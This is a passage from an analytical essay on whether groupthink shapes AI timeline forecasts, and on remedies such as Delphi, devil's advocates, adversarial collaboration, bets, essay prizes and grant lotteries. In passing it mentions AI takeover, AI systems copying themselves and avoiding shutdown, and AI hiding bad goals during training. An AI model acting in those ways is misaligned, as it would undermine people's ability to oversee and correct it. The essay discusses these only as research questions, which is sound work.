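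It is less clear that being an insider makes the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals. If working in the industry pushed people towards early dates, the industry staff should have stood out, though they may differ from the leaders of the biggest laboratories. Outsiders don't always expect slower progress, either. Superforecasters did in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), giving an 8% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would speed up threefold by 2029, compared with 20% among experts. But in the 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

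*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that, in a question put to the panel about three scenarios for 2030, even the one labelled "slow progress" described something close to AGI. Anyone who expected less than that had no suitable answer, so the question may have made fast progress look more normal than respondents thought it was.

Insiders also disagree with one another. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has a median of about 2045 for AI that speeds up world economic growth tenfold. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors had a median of 2033 for AGI in July 2025. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed their own views between those of the two co-authors, then worked through the numbers and found they were later than both for the more advanced systems. They admitted that their views weren't very stable. This looks more like people using a few well-known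 forecasters as reference points than a community with a single date.

### What doubters say it costs them

Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, made the best-known complaint in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", arguing that predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon brings in money whether or not the prediction is right. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project received more than a billion euros from the European Union but produced no such simulation. In the 1980s Japan's Fifth Generation computer project alarmed the United States, and some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get more government funding.

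These cases show an incentive, but most don't involve anyone penalising a skeptic. Taylor's own experience is more relevant. She wrote that a well-regarded person in the field had discouraged her from publishing on the technical arguments, because getting people to think them through might bring AGI sooner. She also described an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret to avoid hastening it. Both may have been sincere, like the scientists in Clark and colleagues' review who discourage an idea to protect others, but they still made early dates harder to challenge.

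Taylor thought the treatment of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of neural networks, showed a similar problem. In 2018 Marcus shared an article in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, seemed to agree with him about their limits. Other researchers replied that Marcus offered no alternative, or that he should make his case at a machine learning conference rather than in a magazine. Taylor argued that if critics must offer a solution, every acceptable criticism will come with a new reason to expect AGI soon.

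The point about the rule is a good one, but a scolding on Twitter is a mild penalty, and Taylor added a note saying that some of Marcus's critics were themselves promoting later dates. A commenter objected that most of the people they knew with short timelines worked at non-profits, and that many of the researchers Taylor criticised were professors. Non-profits also need donors, so the incentive remains, but commercial fundraising is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. Taylor also said she didn't think most people were consciously lying, so "scam" is a misleading word for what she described.

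Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who promotes research on enhancing human intelligence, recalled discussing the subject with more than five funders connected to effective altruism, LessWrong or reducing existential risk. All of them told him that it didn't matter because timelines were short. Holly Elmore's *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) describes people making a similar choice about their own work, dropping projects that might not peak until 2029 and spending months looking for quicker, worse ones.

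A short timeline doesn't by itself justify rejecting a slow project. If a project needs 20 years and a funder thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive first and make it pointless, the project is still the better choice if it would do more than 3.3 times as much good per dollar as the best quick project in the other 30% of cases. A funder who says "timelines are short" without considering that ratio hasn't given an adequate reason for the rejection. But Benson-Tilsen was reporting short conversations from memory, and the funders may have had other objections to human enhancement that they preferred not to mention. They were also rejecting a project, not punishing him for his timeline.

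Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that a herd effect had everyone in Silicon Valley working on the same thing, leaving little room for approaches that might turn out better. He had recently left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company based on a different approach. A firm that privately doubts language models may still build them for fear of falling behind if its rivals turn out to be right, much as the companies van Lente described felt obliged to join a race once their rivals had.

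LeCun's complaint is about methods, and it affects timelines only if the popular method fails. He is also an awkward example of a silenced dissenter, since he can raise money and get his doubts into newspapers, which a junior engineer with the same doubts couldn't do. LeCun was also among those who rebuked Marcus in 2018, telling him that LeCun and others were at least trying to do something about the limits.

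This testimony makes it plausible that some doubters have suffered for voicing their doubts, but it doesn't show how many, or whether people who expected AGI unusually soon suffered less. There is also some evidence against suppression. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording after outsiders criticised how it had reported the question about 2030, and Barnett and others openly defend late dates on the forums that the AI safety community reads.

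### Pressure, evidence or selection?

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recalled a strong feeling a few years earlier, among effective altruists who worked on the long-term future, that AGI was more likely than not to come soon. People had even debated whether students should start a doctorate in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they finished. Garfinkel said that this feeling had since faded.

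Garfinkel didn't think new evidence could fully explain the change, because many of the arguments for the calmer view could have been made a decade earlier, and some had been. He blamed too much deference and mistaken impressions of how confident prominent people were. If he was right, people had agreed earlier partly because they were copying each other's views. He did not describe anyone being afraid to disagree.

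He also warned that his memory might be exaggerated. Another researcher replied that his account mostly didn't match their own memory, and recalled an extreme range of opinion even within the institute. But they also remembered some bizarre deference in 2016 and 2017, including long discussions of cryptic remarks that someone had heard third-hand. For a while people were worried because "people at OpenAI had short timelines", without knowing which people or how short.

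In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of how the AI safety community holds together, which began as research at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They looked at web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that the community's recruitment and its production of knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads the community's papers in the evenings, and who at every stage meets people who already take AGI seriously.

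This convincingly describes how self-selection could work, but it doesn't test whether anyone changed their mind under pressure. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded rival communities, and a student who joined a group of AI skeptics might follow a very similar path. The special issue that carried the study raised the same worry about the field's critics. Its editors wrote, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seemed to constrain what mainstream computer science publications could say.

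How forecasts have moved is some of the best evidence against pressure as the main explanation. People who feared looking insufficiently committed should find it easy to move their dates earlier and hard to move them later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks the group's medians back to 2018. The co-author with a median of 2033 moved it from 2031 in mid-2025, partly because of corrections to the group's model. In 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier. Janis would not predict that a group would respond to criticism by moving its date in the unwelcome direction.

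Outsiders' views have also moved towards those of insiders. The combined forecast in AI Impacts' survey moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, twice as much as the experts did. Few of these people need the goodwill of the AI safety community. They could have been copying its members, but they had also seen the same new systems.

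Evidence therefore explains fairly well why forecasts moved in the direction they did. It doesn't explain why some insiders initially forecast so much earlier dates than other informed people did, and self-selection probably accounts for much of that gap. The third step in the argument looks weakest. To defend it, a critic would need to show that insiders privately expect later dates than they state, and nobody has produced good evidence of this.

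### The opposite charge

For a long time, expecting AGI soon was the embarrassing position. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, recalled that talking about AGI in the early 2000s marked a person as a crank, and that colleagues at conferences were still rolling their eyes when the company started. A young researcher who wanted a university job had good reason to avoid the subject. Such reactions go unrecorded, though, and an academic who thought AGI was centuries away would have rolled their eyes without meaning to suppress anything.

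Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, extended the charge to the AI safety community's own funders. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, said that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford had held badly mistaken views before ChatGPT, and that these views had controlled funding. His main example was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation training a transformative AI would take and when someone could afford it. Cotra's median estimate was about 2050. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him in person that views like hers would determine MIRI's chances of a grant.

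He asked readers to prove him wrong by showing that people with shorter timelines were deciding where substantial money went, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Evidence that it had tolerated dissenting discussion or invited dissenters to parties wouldn't count. This distinction is sensible, since an organisation can let people disagree and still ignore them when it makes decisions.

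The replies challenge several parts of his account. The philosopher Toby Ord, himself one of the Oxford effective altruists, reported an exercise he ran in 2017 with well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, not including its director, Nick Bostrom. Each drew a curve showing their probability of AGI by each date, without seeing anyone else's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, was also Ord's own answer and was then 17 years away.

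Ord's figures are good evidence against the claim about Oxford, because people gave their answers separately and long before the dispute. They also help explain Garfinkel's memory. William MacAskill recalled in the same thread a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when a couple of leading safety researchers argued for AGI within about five years. Only one of Ord's eight respondents had a median within ten years, so the alarm was apparently real, but most of these colleagues didn't share the forecast behind it. But eight people from one institute can't represent the whole movement, and the institute didn't control Open Philanthropy's grants.

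The most important reply about the grants seems to be from Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. In *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today*, on Cold Takes, he had put the chance of AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. In LessWrong's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he raised his estimate to more than 50% by about 2031 and accepted that his old dates might count as bad. But he said he had spent a lot of time asking what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained, and he thought a 10% chance by 2036 had been quite enough to justify urgent action.

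Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree mainly about whether a funder's median AGI date matters. A funder can have a median of 2060 and still spend most of its money preparing for AGI by 2036, if it thinks money would do more good in that case. Another commenter believed Open Philanthropy had done roughly this, and pointed out that Karnofsky had said in 2016 that a greater than 10% chance within 20 years was important to how highly he prioritised AI. Yudkowsky answered that money given "just in case" tends to produce papers that do more harm than good. Settling this would require records of which proposals the funder rejected and why, and no one in the thread had them.

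A former grantee of Open Philanthropy agreed that "about 30 years" was a fair summary of the funder's view around 2020, but remembered a staff member refusing to give an opinion so that grantees wouldn't shape their beliefs to match it. The grantee found this frustrating. The precaution suggests the staff took the danger of conformity seriously, although grantees could still have guessed the funder's view from Cotra's report. The grantee thought people deferred to Open Philanthropy more for its reputation for good thinking than for its money, and that the rationalist community deferred to Yudkowsky just as much.

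Some people with short timelines did keep quiet. One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who wanted to take early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They worried that others would decide AI was worth getting involved in and ignore the risk. Their motive was discretion rather than fear of colleagues, but the secrecy left colleagues unaware of how many people took early dates seriously. Taylor complained about this kind of secrecy a year after the talk.

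Other evidence of bias is weaker. One commenter repeated a rumour that academics had described MIRI to Open Philanthropy as cranks, and that the funder had kept its distance to protect its credibility. The commenter said the published account of a grant to MIRI supported this, because the funder had considered amounts from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chosen the lowest partly for the signal it would send. Keeping the grant low for appearances would be consistent with bias, but it could reflect doubts about MIRI's research as easily as doubts about its timelines.

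Later in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky also complained that when Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its views, all the money went to arguments for later dates or lower risk. The winning essays seem to lean that way. One of the top prizes in 2023 went to an argument that low interest rates showed markets weren't expecting transformative AI soon. But judges can only reward what people submit, and nobody can apply Martin's double standard test without the losing essays.

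Open Philanthropy has been accused of waiting until shorter timelines were respectable before publishing a report that implied them, because the report came out only two months after ChatGPT. Someone who had worked on the report replied that its basic model existed by December 2021 and that a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT. They said the year in between was spent on feedback and checks. If this is accurate, the timing was mostly a coincidence.

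Several people also questioned whether the funder's dates had been bad. The blogger titotal noted that nobody could yet say, because AGI had not arrived. Barnett pointed out that Cotra had forecast when AI would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, and he still considered 2050 a reasonable median for that. Owen Cotton-Barratt, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, thought her report had been flawed but helpful, because it set out its reasoning for others to attack. Yudkowsky thought it would have been better to say "I don't know" than to publish a calculation with false premises. A reader of Astral Codex Ten observed that people ignore predictions that sound absurd, but that forecasters who soften a prediction to make it believable also make it useless.

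In the same thread, Yudkowsky described a doubt he had withheld even though no one had threatened him. He said he had disliked the title of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, because it would hurt credibility if 2027 passed quietly. He hadn't objected because he didn't expect an objection to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early on for advice and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky agreed that he might have made a mistake.

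### Who has been right so far

In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in a tournament on long-term risks. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the relevant fields 8.6%, though a commenter in Yudkowsky's thread noted that another table in the tournament's report implied at least 5% for the superforecasters. On a similar question, Yudkowsky had given 16% and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano 8%. The result favours Yudkowsky over the superforecasters by about seven to one, but over Christiano by only two to one.

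The superforecasters did worse on spending. They predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. Cotra had predicted runs of $1 billion by 2025, in a report that Yudkowsky considered far too conservative.

Forecasts have continued to lag behind AI progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and both experts and superforecasters predicted about 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes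 from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Many predictions that gave a date for AI progress have been too early. The researchers who alarmed MacAskill's colleagues in 2017 expected AGI within about five years, and one of Ord's eight had a median of 2024. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, compares the mood in AI to that of the self-driving car industry in 2018, when Waymo announced that it would buy up to 62,000 minivans. Lee, a journalist, was excited at the time, but Waymo bought only a small fraction of the minivans.

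People who expected fast progress have so far been more accurate about test scores and spending, and less accurate about when machines would replace people at work. This is consistent with AI improving quickly on tasks that are easy to score but taking longer to become useful. The pattern also partly reflects which forecasts can be checked. Until AGI arrives, only forecasts whose dates have passed can be proved wrong, so any list of failed AGI forecasts will contain only those that were too early.

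Medians can make disagreements about timelines look bigger than they are. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's 2020 forecast gave an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Suppose someone with short timelines had said 40%. If transformative AI arrives by then, that person will have given the outcome 2.2 times the probability Cotra did. If it doesn't, Cotra will have given the outcome about 1.4 times the probability that person did. Neither result would justify calling the less accurate forecaster foolish.

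A good forecasting record wouldn't show that a community was free of groupthink either, because a group that ignores its doubters can still be right. Suppose forecasters face ten questions, and progress turns out to be faster than most people expected on eight of them. Someone who answers "sooner" to everything out of loyalty will get eight right without having thought about any of them, and only the other two will test their judgment. The tournament's wider results help check for this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall across 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, many of them not about AI.

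Insiders' agreement should still count for somewhat less, mainly because many of them started with similar beliefs and learned from the same few forecasters. But that is not evidence that AGI will arrive later. Someone who ignored every insider and relied only on the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who were far more cautious than Kokotajlo, would still expect about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

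## Remedies and how well they work

People who run meetings, forecasts, grant programmes and journals can make disagreement easier, but each remedy addresses only some of the causes of silence. For example, an appointed critic may raise objections that a committee lacks, but does nothing for a researcher who left the field after losing a grant. Most studies of these remedies measure how much people argue or whether they change their minds, and far fewer measure whether people end up closer to the truth.

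### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A committee can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the option it favours. The role gives its holder some protection because everyone knows the chair assigned it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent, and *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her description of one experiment. Each participant favoured low compensation in a case and learned that two other people did too. A third person either agreed, argued sincerely for high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted the arguments, so they were identical in both versions. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

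Facing a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes a second experiment, which compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned argument, one known to reject it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. Being labelled a devil's advocate therefore seems to weaken a person's argument, even when they believe it. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. She also said that a sincere dissenter can free other people to disagree, even when the dissenter is wrong.

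Devil's advocates can help. In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions after reading a devil's advocate's critique than after reading only an expert's recommendation. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Of the 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. Every group used one method or the other, so the experiment doesn't show how either compares with ordinary discussion.

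These were short laboratory tasks, but the results suggest that a workshop on AGI should invite someone who really expects a different date, rather than ask someone who agrees with the group to argue for one. However, a sincere dissenter has to live with a reputation for dissent afterwards.

A group can also turn a sincere dissenter into a devil's advocate. George Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed escalating the Vietnam War. James Thomson, who had served on the White House staff, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate. This let them feel they had heard his side, and the escalation continued.

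### Private estimates before discussion

In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method to stop prominent or talkative experts from dominating a forecast. Each expert privately sends a coordinator an estimate and the reasons for it. The coordinator circulates the range of estimates and the reasons without names, and the experts may then revise their answers. After a few rounds, the coordinator usually reports the median. The method would have let Lena, who kept quiet at the fusion workshop, give her date without the speaker knowing it was hers. Like sparse communication in Zollman's model, it also keeps early opinions from spreading too quickly.

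In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. They were also more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, again with two ties. But many of these studies used students and questions whose answers the researchers already knew, which is very different from forecasting AGI. An earlier review, by Fred Woudenberg in 1991, found no good evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods. Woudenberg thought experts converged mainly because seeing the group's answer put pressure on them to conform.

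If Woudenberg was right, the first round is the most valuable, and coordinators should publish it alongside the last. Toby Ord's 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute was in effect a first round on its own, and it revealed a range of dates that alarm about short timelines had hidden that year.

Private estimates can't correct for self-selection, though, and in a small specialty colleagues may recognise an anonymous expert's favourite argument.

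### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a test or a set of questions that could settle their dispute. Dealing with real opponents rather than imagined ones should reduce stereotyping. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a project in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

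Eleven participants were experts who worried about AI and had been recommended by other effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The other 11, nine superforecasters and two experts, doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

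| Median answer | Risk skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
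| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics contributed little even to the concerned group's five-point drop. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of the six credited the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap either.

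The groups nearly agreed that very capable AI would arrive this century, but their forecasts of when it would take over from humans differed by 405 years. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived.

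Participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

One highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This could mean that people want to fit in, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people trust their peers to notice important evidence. Their study couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

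The project suggests that more talking alone would not bring the two camps to agree. The institute's larger 2022 tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments for four months, and that neither side materially changed the other's views.

Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration on other subjects tend to like it. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 projects. Most found these projects harder than their usual work but thought the results were better. Serious conflict was rare. People rarely abandoned a theory, though one participant said they open their minds "a little wider." However, nobody who had abandoned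 such a project replied, and two of the three researchers have promoted the method. Psychologists can also settle many disputes by running an experiment together, whereas AGI forecasters have to wait to see who was right.

### Public bets

A bet requires both sides to name a date and agree on what would count as the predicted event. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered people with short timelines a bet that AI would not soon reach milestones such as high scores on mathematics and programming tests. By March 2023 Barnett had conceded that he would probably lose. The feedback was unusually quick, but it didn't settle the larger dispute, and Barnett still defends long timelines.

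Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they win, so when Yudkowsky made such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in 2017, Caplan paid first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Because Yudkowsky has the use of the money for 13 years, the bet can be worthwhile for him even if he thinks AI will probably not end the world by then. If he can earn 3% a year after inflation, his $100 will grow to about $147. The bet is then worthwhile if he thinks the chance of having to pay is below about 73%, which means a chance of more than about 27% that AI ends the world. The bet is therefore weaker evidence of his beliefs than it seems, and with so little at stake, both men might have taken it for fun.

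A single bet is also weak evidence of good judgment. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would not rise over the next ten years. Simon won, but he would have lost over many other ten-year periods. Public bets are probably least useful to people who are already afraid to speak, since junior researchers can less easily afford to lose the money and have more to fear from losing in public.

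### Prizes for criticism

A funder can pay for criticism, which should help if researchers are avoiding conclusions they think the funder dislikes. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for essays that might influence its views on AI timelines and risk. It received 135 entries, and six won (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

| Prize | Winner | Subject of the essay |
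|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Why financial markets do not seem to expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Why evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | Why AI is unlikely to hide bad goals during training |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | What comparable past events suggest about the chance of AI takeover |
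| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | Why training AI to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How allowing for uncertainty changes estimates of AI risk |

The Forecasting Research Institute also received $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which the funder called the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

In his forum thread about the results, Schukraft described the winning entries as more skeptical of AI risk than the judges were, so by his account all six disputed the funder's views to some extent. Only one was mainly about dates, which disappointed Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on that question. A commenter listed several other entries worth reading, including one in which Marius Hobbhahn argued that Cotra's method should lead to shorter timelines. Yudkowsky complained that all the money had gone to arguments for later dates or lower risk. The judges evidently had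 at least one essay on the other side, but its loss, among 129 losing entries, is hardly evidence of bias.

Schukraft said the essays had not moved the judges' views "a ton". The funder's later grants went in the opposite direction to what most of the winning essays would suggest. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to its main AI safety programmes in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It gives shorter timelines as one reason for the increase.

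The contest may still have been sincere, since judges can reward a good argument they disagree with, and AI has progressed quickly since 2023. But the judges never said which of the winning arguments they accepted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, expected the effort to go to waste for that reason. Publishing the judges' estimates from before and after they read the essays would have taken little effort and shown how much the essays changed their views.

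### Grant lotteries and independent funders

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak proposals, may fund the outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. This limits the effect of reviewers' shared preferences on close decisions. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for one type of grant since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its reviewers cannot choose between proposals. In a survey of New Zealand applicants published in 2020, 63% accepted the lottery for that type of grant, but only 40% accepted lotteries for other types. So funders can run lotteries without losing applicants' support, but this evidence doesn't show whether lotteries help dissenters or improve research.

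In the earlier example, 88% of the researchers remaining after five rounds of renewals expected early arrival. If a lottery narrowed the two groups' renewal rates from 90% and 60% to 82.5% and 67.5%, the figure would be 73%. That's an improvement, unless the people who expected late arrival had written worse proposals, in which case the lottery would fund worse research. A lottery also wouldn't help anyone who didn't apply or whose proposal failed the first screening.

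Having more funders could also help, and would go some way towards the more democratic field that Cremer and Kemp wanted. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* roughly estimates that Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026, as Longview Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation and others expand. But these totals count some money twice, and not all of the funders are independent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons use the same selection process and both receive money from Jaan Tallinn. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the company's critics may not regard it as much of an alternative.

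Coefficient Giving has made it harder for strangers to apply in at least one area. Its staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that as their timelines shortened, they closed an open call for proposals so that they could spend more time seeking out people to fill gaps they had identified. Without an open call, someone with an unorthodox idea depends on a grantmaker noticing them. However, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so fewer people can veto an odd project.

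Having several independent funders can also make it easier for a bad project to get funded. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* analyses cases in which any one of several people can act alone, so whether the action happens depends on whoever is most optimistic about it. If each of ten funders has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will fund it. A careful funder would therefore ask why everyone else had declined. But a funder who always deferred to the others would reject the unorthodox projects that independent funders are meant to support.

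### Independent checks of published claims

Danchev and colleagues found that claims about drugs and genes replicated more often when separate teams supported them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles that would make such checks routine in AI safety. Researchers making a major safety claim would release their materials and commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. Critiques would appear alongside the original paper. Reviewers would give the work a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. Researchers could withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details if they explained what was missing and how others could get access.

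In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their own limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim.

Ten papers is a small sample. Even if one in ten alignment papers cited an independent check, a random sample of ten would contain none 35% of the time. Navaie's 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 0% to 27.8%. He argues that even the upper end means the practice cannot be common, which is fair if the sample is representative and he classified the papers correctly. But he did all the classifying himself, and he also proposed the remedy. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second person classifying them, is under way. If it also found none in 30 papers, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

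A more serious problem with the measure is that a new paper can rarely cite an independent check of its own result, because other teams usually check a claim after it is published. Counting the replications and audits that appeared over the next few years would be fairer, and doing the same for other fields would show whether AI safety is unusual. Navaie's code also recommends devil's advocates, but Nemeth's experiments suggest they are a poor substitute for people who actually doubt the claim.

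Outsiders can check the calculation behind a forecast of when AGI will arrive, even though nobody can replicate the forecast itself. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project made corrections. This worked because the group had published its model. It also took a skilled critic a lot of unpaid work, and a small specialty may have few people who are both able to do such a check and independent of the group.

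### When the majority is right

Dissent takes time even without the bad faith that worried Biddle and Leuschner. If the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's project were close to the averages, participants spent about 1,200 hours on it in total. By contrast, Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million for an institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. The institute will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

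As an invented example, suppose a funder is considering another $10 million grant, with a 20% chance of being worthless and an 80% chance of producing $12.5 million in benefits. A two-month review by critics would catch a worthless grant half the time and never block a good one, saving $1 million on average. If the delay reduces a good grant's benefits by 5%, it costs $0.5 million on average, so the review is worth doing. If the delay reduces them by more than 10%, the funder should skip the review.

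A group with short timelines will tend to think it has no time for reviews, much as some safety researchers feel they have no time to write papers. One partial solution is to set the length of reviews before discussing any particular grant. A funder could also pay for the first few months of work while critics are still arguing, and hold back the rest until they finish.
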